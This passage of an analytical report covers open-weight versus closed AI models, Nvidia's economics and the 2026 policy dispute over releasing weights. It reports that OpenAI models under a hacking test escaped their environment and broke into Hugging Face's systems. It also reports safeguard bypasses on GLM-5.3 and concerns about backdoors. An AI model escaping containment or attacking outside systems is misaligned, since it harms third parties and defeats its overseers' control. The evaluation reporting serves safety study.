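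*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models do on unfamiliar work. If such training raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores, it also makes estimates of how fast prices fall too high, since a cheap open model may match an older closed model on a well-known test without matching it elsewhere.

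Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. In Cloutier and colleagues' comparison, open models didn't fully catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o more quickly, in December 2024. But the history of the gap depends on how it is measured. On yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap around the release of R1 a month later.

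#### Do closed developers still charge a premium?

Open models can be far cheaper to use. The Decoder reported that on a set of strategy and operations tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task, more than 100 times the 3 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored 12 points higher. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to run through the full Artificial Analysis index, $9,940 instead of $4,970, for a score only 5.7% higher (The Decoder).

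Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that business customers keep paying these prices despite complaints about cost. That may be rational where mistakes are expensive, because a slightly more reliable model can easily save more than a few dollars per task.

The premium varies, though. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, costs a fifth less than Fable 5. Below the most capable models, the premium can almost disappear, as it did in July with Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

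### How much of the effect is Nvidia's?

Chinese developers make most of the open models that compete with the leading labs' models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) named three that were comparable to leading closed models at a sixth to a half of the price: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. The top five open models in September were also Chinese, according to results archived by the newsletter The Code. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open models with 44 points, compared with 53 for the best closed models.

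When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, it was the most capable American open model. It scored 48, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 33, but behind Kimi K2.6 at 54 (The Decoder). *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* also places it behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. By December, its score of 12 on a harder index was half the median for large open models, and its output price of $2.30 was above their median of $1.84. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20. Nemotron was faster than most, finishing a task in 4.7 minutes compared with a median of 14.2.

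A buyer looking for the best or cheapest open model would therefore rarely have chosen Nemotron 3 Ultra, and developers of closed models had little reason to cut prices because of it. This weakens the argument that Nvidia has commoditized the model layer, though it is weaker evidence about whether Nvidia wants to.

Customers who avoid Chinese models are the most likely exception, but many of them can use a cheap closed model instead. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 on a version of the index where Kimi K2.6 scored 43, and Kimi K2.6 was better than Nemotron 3 Ultra. Luna's successor costs 50 cents per million output tokens, less than a quarter of Nemotron's price. Nemotron may well have lowered costs for customers who want to hold the weights themselves but can't use Chinese models, and for those who need speed above all. Nobody seems to have measured by how much.

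The usage figures also suggest a small effect. In the 30 days to August 2026, NVIDIA counted 137 million requests to the four main Nemotron 3 models on its own hosting service. Even if every request used 100,000 tokens, the total would be less than half a trillion tokens a day, or about 1% of what the hosting company Fireworks was processing that summer. The count leaves out other hosts and companies that run Nemotron themselves. Nemotron models had around 19 million downloads from Hugging Face in the same period, but one company's servers may download the same model many times.

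Nvidia may have had a larger indirect effect through the training data, recipes and software it publishes, but that effect is hard to measure because a model's price doesn't show which parts of its training came from Nvidia. Improvements in chips are easier to measure, and Nvidia has probably done far more to make AI cheaper through its chips than through its open models.

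## Does cheaper AI move profit from model developers to Nvidia?

Nvidia earns far more than any model developer, but open models are probably not the main reason. Its profit margin was at least as high before open models became serious competitors. The labs that cheap models threaten are also among the largest users of Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could lose sales if those labs had less money to spend.

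### Where the profit is now

About 67% of Nvidia's revenue is operating profit. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, roughly double that of a year earlier.

At the pace SemiAnalysis estimated in August, Anthropic's revenue is a little over $16 billion a quarter. Even if Anthropic had trained and run its models for free, it would have earned only about a fifth of Nvidia's operating profit.

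Gross margins overstate how profitable the labs are because they normally subtract the cost of serving customers but not the cost of training the next model. A lab can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still lose money. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia cited OpenAI's gross margins and Anthropic's revenue growth to investors as signs of demand, which suggests that it doesn't want those margins to disappear.

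Lenders seem to have doubts about model developers too. NVIDIA (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that these developers and the newer AI cloud companies need a lot of computing power but can't yet borrow on the terms that financially strong companies get. Nvidia has started using its own credit to support some of them.

Companies that host open models probably have the least room for profit. Fireworks was processing 40 trillion tokens a day in the summer of 2026. At 50 cents per million tokens, Tunguz's estimate of the price for the most popular models, that would bring in $7.3 billion a year, and Fireworks would still have to pay for chips and electricity. Nvidia sells that much in about six days. Nvidia has said that Fireworks and three other hosts cut the cost of AI by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips. Because hosts compete to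 serve the same models, most of that saving probably went to their customers.

### Did open models put it there?

Nvidia's gross margin was 78.4% in the quarter to April 2024. It has since fallen to 74.8%, even though open models have narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones, and the company expects the margin to fall further.

In the earlier example, the chipmaker gained from a free model mainly by raising its chip prices by half. If Nvidia were doing this on a large scale, its gross margin should have risen, because raising a chip's price doesn't raise the cost of making it. The margin did rise from 72.4% to 75.0% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but Nvidia attributes this to selling more of its Blackwell Ultra systems. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia is changing its pricing for the next fiscal year because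 its own costs are rising.

Nvidia's profit has therefore grown because it sells much more hardware at a similar margin. Cheap models could be one cause, since they may have increased demand. But Nvidia can't make as much hardware as its customers want. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in the next year, but it expected only about 70% because of limited supply.

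During such a shortage, the extra demand from a free model mostly makes the queue for chips longer. Nvidia could profit from this by raising prices, as the chipmaker did in the scarce-chip version of the example. Judging by its margins, it has mostly chosen not to. It may be holding back to keep large customers from switching to other chips, or because it expects the shortage to end. Either way, the extra demand that the commoditization argument relies on doesn't seem to be adding much to Nvidia's profit at the moment.

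### What happened after DeepSeek R1?

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, the best-known sign that investors thought cheap AI would hurt the company. The shares rose about 9% the next day but didn't pass their price from before the drop until June, partly because new tariffs pulled down the whole market in the spring.

Investors feared that developers of efficient models would buy fewer chips. Others think cheaper models will increase use so much that total demand for chips will rise. This is called a Jevons effect, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made it worthwhile to use engines in many more places.

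Which view is right depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method lets each chip do k times as much work, and the price of AI falls to 1/k of what it was. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, use grows by a factor of k^ε. Each unit of use now needs only 1/k as many chips, so total demand for chips changes by a factor of

k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

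The table shows the result when AI becomes ten times as efficient.

| Elasticity (ε) | Use afterwards | Chips needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half as many |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | The same number |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as many |

The chip seller gains only if ε is greater than 1. This condition doesn't apply when a lab cuts its price by accepting a smaller margin, because each unit of use then needs as many chips as before.

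The OpenRouter study described earlier found that demand responded only weakly to price, which seems to favor the pessimists. But its data mainly show how existing AI users choose between models. A Jevons effect would come largely from work that nobody would have given to AI at the old price, and the study provides little evidence about such work.

Nvidia's sales are a better test because they include every kind of use. DeepSeek released R1 in the last week of the Nvidia quarter that ended in January 2025. The figures come from Nvidia, except those for the last quarter.

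| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $30.8 billion | 17% |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | 16% |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 10% |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 5% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 25% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 22% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 21% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 18% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 21% |

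Growth slowed for two quarters after R1, at least partly because the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025. The restriction forced Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it no longer needed. Growth then picked up, and in November Nvidia's executives told investors they had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the following 14 months (Fortune, 2025). In the quarter to October 2026, data center revenue was three times as high as when R1 came out.

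The investors who expected efficient models to shrink the market for chips were wrong, at least over this period. It's harder to show that R1 increased chip sales, because Blackwell reached customers in large numbers during the same months and the labs raised a great deal of money to spend on computing. Models could also do more valuable work, which would have increased demand even if prices had stayed the same. R1 belonged to a new type of model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. These models use more tokens per answer, so their spread increased the need for chips even where the price per token fell.

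### Was Kimi K3 the same kind of shock?

Chip shares fell again in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Investors were again worried about efficient models, but K3 is very large and cost almost as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model of similar quality.

K3 was therefore a bigger threat to the labs' margins than to the number of chips each task needs. If the commoditization argument is right, a chip seller should welcome a model like that. Investors may have misunderstood what was new about K3, or they may have understood it and worried that labs earning less would buy fewer chips.

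Orders showed no sign of falling over the following months. On August 26, more than a month after K3's release, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in October. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 7% above the forecast. Customers had probably ordered much of that hardware before July, and about $20 billion of the revenue came from Vera Rubin, which Nvidia had only just begun to ship.

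Nvidia's orders to its suppliers are more informative, because it places them after seeing what its customers plan to buy. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October (the October figure is from secwatch.observer). Nvidia would be very unlikely to have added $111 billion in the three months after K3's release if its large customers had been losing interest.

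Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4%. Limited supply could explain the small increase, and Nvidia comfortably beat its previous forecast. A few quarters are too short to show what would happen to chip sales if open models kept the labs' margins down for years.

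### What if the labs become poorer?

Cheap models could hurt some of Nvidia's best customers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing power with revenue from their models and money from investors, who invest because they expect high profits later. If free models made those profits unlikely, the labs would have to cut spending. They would probably cut training before inference, since customers pay for inference immediately. In the earlier example, the chipmaker lost most of its gain from a free model if the lab had been spending all its profit on training chips.

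Nvidia doesn't publish the share of its sales that depends on the labs, but its filings contain some clues. In the six months to July 2026, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue. Many direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these shares don't show who uses the chips. Nvidia therefore also estimates what its indirect customers buy. It reports that some of them each account for 10% or more of revenue, and that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

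In August 2026, Colette Kress spoke about the labs as if Nvidia's success depended on theirs. According to Fortune (2026), she expected them "to become the largest technology companies in history" and said only a lack of computing power was limiting their growth. Her forecast is inconsistent with expecting the model layer to lose its profits.

#### What Nvidia owns

Nvidia has also invested in the labs. In 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, then in November agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. As part of that agreement, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, where Claude runs on Nvidia's systems.

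Fortune reports that by August 2026 Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. That total covers all the labs, so OpenAI's part must have been less than half of the $100 billion originally planned.

On July 26, Nvidia held $99 billion of shares and similar investments in AI labs and other companies, and had promised to invest another $25 billion. These holdings gained $23.7 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax. Nvidia doesn't say how much of the gain came from model developers. But if cheap models reduced the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, the loss would appear in Nvidia's results.

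Critics call this kind of arrangement circular because Nvidia invests in a customer that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. The investment can still make sense if the lab later earns enough from its own customers to keep buying chips, but otherwise Nvidia will have paid for part of its own sales.

#### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia made its largest commitment to a lab in August 2026. OpenAI will lease data centers at an Ohio campus from the developer SB Energy for 20 years, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the rent and power payments. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

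In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia doesn't require this of people who download Nemotron. The campus's computing equipment will need about 4.25 gigawatts, so this one contract probably protects more of Nvidia's sales from rival chips than all the features of its free models.

Nvidia could survive the failure of a lab. The full $105 billion guarantee equals about four months of operating profit at the current rate, and it doesn't start to take effect until the first building is ready, in fiscal 2029. If all Nvidia's investments lost half their July value, the loss would equal about two months of operating profit. Losing the labs' future orders would probably hurt Nvidia more, especially since it has promised its own suppliers $390 billion.

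### The labs' move to custom chips

Rich labs don't necessarily spend their money on Nvidia's hardware. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. That same month, Amazon said it had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in data centers it had built for Anthropic, and that it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. OpenAI announced that, with help from the chip company Broadcom, it would install 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design by the end of 2029, more than twice the capacity covered by Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

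These were announcements, and companies often install hardware later than planned. But they suggest that what is good for the labs isn't always good for Nvidia. Anthropic might spend an extra billion dollars of profit on TPUs. And if Google's Gemini wins customers from a model that runs on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia may lose sales.

Custom chips also help large buyers negotiate. A company that can move some of its work to its own chips can ask Nvidia for a lower price, even if most of its work stays on Nvidia's chips. A small company or a hospital doesn't have this option. According to The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*, Nvidia has good reason to invest in newer cloud and AI companies because some of its biggest customers may cut their purchases over time.

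Open models could help Nvidia find more small buyers, because a company that wants to run AI itself needs model weights as well as chips. Jensen Huang described a similar change in Nvidia's August results, saying that one lab had been driving data center construction a year earlier, but now several labs and open models were.

### Are Nvidia's sales spreading out?

Nvidia's sales to smaller buyers have grown much faster than its sales to the largest cloud and internet companies. Between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises rose from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion, while revenue from the largest companies rose from $35.1 billion to $60.1 billion. The smaller buyers' share of data center sales rose from 31% to 44%.

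But this probably makes Nvidia's sales look more spread out than they are. Nvidia reports that the largest cloud companies also rent capacity from AI clouds, so some of the money in the fast-growing category comes from the same few companies. Labs rent from AI clouds too, so a chip that Nvidia sells to CoreWeave may end up running a closed model.

The figures for direct customers are also ambiguous. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers supplied 39% of Nvidia's revenue. A year later, Nvidia reported only one large enough to list separately, at 16%. But large customers' share of the money owed to Nvidia rose, from 56% across three customers in January 2026 to 70% across five in July.

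Nvidia is also supporting some of the new demand itself. Under agreements it introduced in mid-2026, AI clouds buy its hardware and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity, usually for six years. The clouds can instead sell the capacity to other customers at better rates, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. These promises totaled $36 billion in July. They let smaller clouds buy hardware before finding customers for it, but Nvidia must pay for the capacity if those customers don't appear.

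The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that Nvidia will have to lend more as its sales shift towards companies with weaker finances. He points out that its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in a single quarter, after hardly changing for two years. This isn't good evidence about smaller buyers, because Tunguz also reports that Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers", meaning those with strong credit.

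A broader market would make Nvidia less vulnerable to losing one big customer, but the new buyers may be less able to pay in a downturn. Nvidia credits AI startups, enterprises and governments for the growth so far but doesn't say which models they run, so it is unclear how much open models have contributed.

### Cheap models or rich labs?

The earlier example can show when a chip seller should want each. Let s be the amount the lab spends on the chipmaker's training chips for every 1 of profit it earns. It can be greater than 1, because labs also spend investors' money. If all prices stay as they were in the example and chips still cost nothing to make, the chipmaker's total profit is

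inference profit + s × lab profit

The free model in the middle column is worse than the closed one, with a quality gap of 20.

| s | No free model | Free model, quality gap of 20 | Free model of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 2,222 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| 1.5 | 2,778 | 2,800 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 3,333 | 3,200 | 2,500 |

When the lab buys few training chips, the chipmaker does best if an equally good free model destroys the lab's business. When the lab spends twice its profit on training chips, the chipmaker is better off with no free model. If the lab spends 1.5 times its profit, the chipmaker does slightly better with a free model that limits the lab's prices but leaves it some profit.

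Custom chips lower s. If a lab spends $2 on training chips for every $1 of profit, but half of the $2 goes to TPUs, then s is 1 and Nvidia is again better off with the equally good free model. Each move to TPUs or Trainium therefore gives Nvidia a stronger reason to want cheap models, provided that enough of the extra use runs on Nvidia chips.

The example is too simple to quantify Nvidia's choice. For instance, it leaves out the training chips that developers of free models buy, and it assumes that investment in a lab rises and falls with the lab's profit. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money to spend more on computing than their profits would allow. The real value of s is therefore probably above 1, even though part of the money goes to rival chips. If so, Nvidia currently gains more from rich labs than from free models that could replace them.

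Nvidia's spending is consistent with this. Its report for the July quarter describes $29 billion of cloud commitments as support for its open models and its self-driving software. This description is more specific than those in earlier reports, but it still gives no separate amount for the models. Nvidia's announced investments in frontier labs were much larger, at nearly $50 billion, and the Ohio guarantee could cost it more than both combined. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia can sell an investment later and may never have to pay on a guarantee, while it won't get back what it spends on renting computers. Still, it would be strange for Nvidia to take such large risks on the labs if its main plan were to take away their profits.

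Nvidia probably gains most from backing both the closed labs and open models. It can't control how good free models become, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers influence that more than Nvidia does with Nemotron. If the labs stay well ahead, Nvidia sells them chips and owns part of them. If open models catch up, it can sell chips to the hosts, companies and governments that run them. Both positions lose value if the work moves to other companies' chips, which may be why Nvidia was willing to risk $105 billion on a campus that has to use Nvidia chips.

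## What are the safety arguments for and against releasing capable weights?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and nobody can take it back. The argument for withholding weights is strongest when a model could enable serious harm that no downloadable model could before. It is weaker when similar models are already available, because withholding one more does little to stop attackers and may leave defenders worse equipped. In July 2026, the disagreement over when to withhold weights reached the White House.

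### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, initially only as a service, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered milder measures the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license, and the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

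By July 24 the White House was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of using covert distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), but his threat concerned the alleged theft rather than the danger of publishing weights.

That same day, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organizing the letter and counts 235 signatories by August 2. Microsoft puts the final number at more than 270.

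Google and OpenAI initially held back but signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). According to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply on July 27.

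The Trump administration left open models out of its AI framework in August but was still deciding how to deal with Chinese labs, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Why hold weights back?

The developer of a closed model can screen requests for misuse, close the accounts of people who seem to be planning an attack, and improve its safeguards when somebody gets around them. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model. It can do all this because every request passes through computers that it or a licensed host controls.

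Publishing the weights gives up that control for good. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking ability:

- **Release is permanent.** People copy the weights and pass them on, so a developer that discovers a danger later can't recall the model.
- **Nobody can monitor use.** Someone who runs the model on a private machine doesn't have to show anyone the requests or the answers.
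- **Users can remove the safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can often undo this, and anyone with the weights can train the model further.

These three points show that a developer loses control of any model whose weights it releases, even a harmless one. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do and on how hard it is to defend against.

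Amodei worries most about the balance between attack and defense in biology. In his reply on Anthropic's website, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defense would take years even if everything went well, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers much more than defenders, because even with better advice, defenders would still have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

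Attackers have some advantages in computer security too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), points out that attackers can reuse a successful attack and need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover everything. But a software company can often fix a flaw and send the correction to customers over the internet, whereas vaccines take much longer.

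### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejected a ban on the use of Chinese models by American businesses, because the misuse he worries about is unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse.

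His main concern, though, is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether the weights are open makes no difference to that danger, since a government could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army. His second concern is that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves could have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may make this second group of dangers worse.

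He asked for three things:

- controls on sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with stricter action against smuggling;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei spoke favorably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also thought that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He thought this might be possible because an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten China too.

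His position is compatible with the report in The Decoder, because a company can lobby for limits on Chinese competitors without asking for a ban on open weights. But his position leaves room for blocking particular releases. A mandatory test has little effect unless a model can fail it, and failing could mean that the developer couldn't release the weights, even if open weights in general stayed legal. A closed developer whose model failed could add monitoring and try again, whereas an open developer would have to make the model itself less dangerous.

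### Who wants stronger limits?

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, before and after release, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A government could then allow only models that pass into its market. The United States can't order a company in Beijing to keep its weights private, but it can affect how much that company earns from American customers. A developer that wanted those customers would have a reason to build a safer model.

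Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also argues for going beyond tests. It says Kimi K3 and similar Chinese models alarmed security officials because they combined advanced coding ability, low cost and few guardrails with weights that anyone can download. Some people in the administration also worried that Chinese models might contain backdoors, hidden behavior that a developer or government could exploit after an American company had built the model into its systems.

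Limits on the American market could reduce the danger from backdoors, because the companies at risk are the ones that would have to obey the limits. They would do much less to prevent misuse. As Amodei said of a ban, a criminal can ignore a restriction on businesses, and the weights would still be available from websites in other countries. The limits would reduce misuse only if the prospect of losing American customers persuaded the developer not to publish a dangerous model.

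### Why release the weights?

The July letter accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of a model after release, and that modified versions would be difficult to trace or reverse. But it said that prohibiting open weights was the wrong response and gave several reasons why openness could make AI safer.

#### Defenders need comparable tools

If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find their own weaknesses and respond to attacks. Closed models can be unreliable for this work because a developer that blocks dangerous requests will also block some legitimate ones. A request to examine a program for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or an intruder.

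In July, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards turned down when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but closed models were no help with the defense, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to do security work on the software of the writer's own team.

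Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models also regularly refuse to help professional testers who have written permission to attack a system. It says that running an open model locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted organizations access to a less restricted model. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, and participants in its Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. But this helps only organizations the developer has chosen or approved, and a small company that discovers an intruder may not have time to apply. Mishcon de Reya still prefers wider access of this kind, with users accountable for what they do, to a choice between unrestricted open models and tightly restricted closed ones.

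Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can be essential to a defender, but one case isn't enough to tell which side benefits more overall.

#### Outsiders can inspect the models

The signatories also compared open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and fix faults. AISI notes that some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to the weights. Researchers who can use a closed model only through its developer's service have to rely on the developer for much of what they know about it.

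The comparison with open-source software has limits. A programmer can read source code to see why it fails, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Web browser users also have good reason to install a security fix, because the flaw puts them at risk. If an AI model's flaw is that it helps with cyberattacks, the attackers who use it will keep the old version.

#### Closed models also fail

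Keeping weights closed didn't protect Hugging Face from an attack by OpenAI's models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, and Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Closed weights can also be stolen. Mishcon de Reya thinks closed weights hinder less capable attackers but do very little against a government or anyone else who can train a similar model or steal one.

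This is a good reason to regulate how closed labs test and protect their models, but a weaker argument for publishing weights. OpenAI could stop its models once it knew what was happening. If thousands of strangers had been running copies, stopping one would have left the others running.

#### Concentration is dangerous too

The letter's remaining safety argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If most hospitals or banks used the same model, one breach or fault could affect all of them. The concern extends to political power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

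Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. The dispute is about how to weigh these benefits against misuse. People who mainly fear that a few companies will control a powerful technology may accept more crime and accidents to prevent that, but people who expect AI to make pandemics much easier to start probably won't, because no amount of competition would make up for a pandemic.

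### How well can open models hack?

Government institutes have measured hacking ability more thoroughly than any other risk. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones suited to technical people with little security experience to ones suited to experts with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

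AISI also tests models on a simulated company network of around 20 machines, using a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

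Open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while policymakers were arguing about it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

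In a second test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for about 20. The institutes had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would have had more trouble getting the same results.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if somebody gave it access. K3 was therefore a concern, though it was far less capable at hacking than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted.

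#### GLM-5.3

On August 14 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3, the next major open model, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It spent the time evaluating the model with selected security partners. Then it published the weights under the permissive MIT license (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

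Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that both models were strong at building complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

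Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had just taken the less popular side in a public argument about open models. But Z.ai itself had warned about GLM-5.3's abilities, and CAISI's own assessment in September found it to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The finding about ability is therefore well supported, but the comparison of safeguards comes only from Anthropic.

AISI had warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden improvement in hacking. GLM-5.3 roughly matched it in less than five months, so defenders had only that long to use the restricted model before attackers could download something similar.

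### What is the evidence on biology?

There is much less public evidence on biological risk, although Amodei's example of an attack that defenders can't counter quickly comes from biology. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models.

This result shows that GLM-5.2 was more likely to answer, but not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. A better test would compare how far people with similar training get using the model with how far they get using textbooks and a search engine. Hacking results can't replace that test, and AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, which a model can't supply, though it can explain them.

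Amodei concluded that developers should test for this danger before release instead of assuming an answer. That seems right for a harm nobody could reverse. It also means the public case for restricting today's open models on biological grounds depends mostly on what more capable models might do.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. In symbols,

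marginal risk = expected harm with release − expected harm without release

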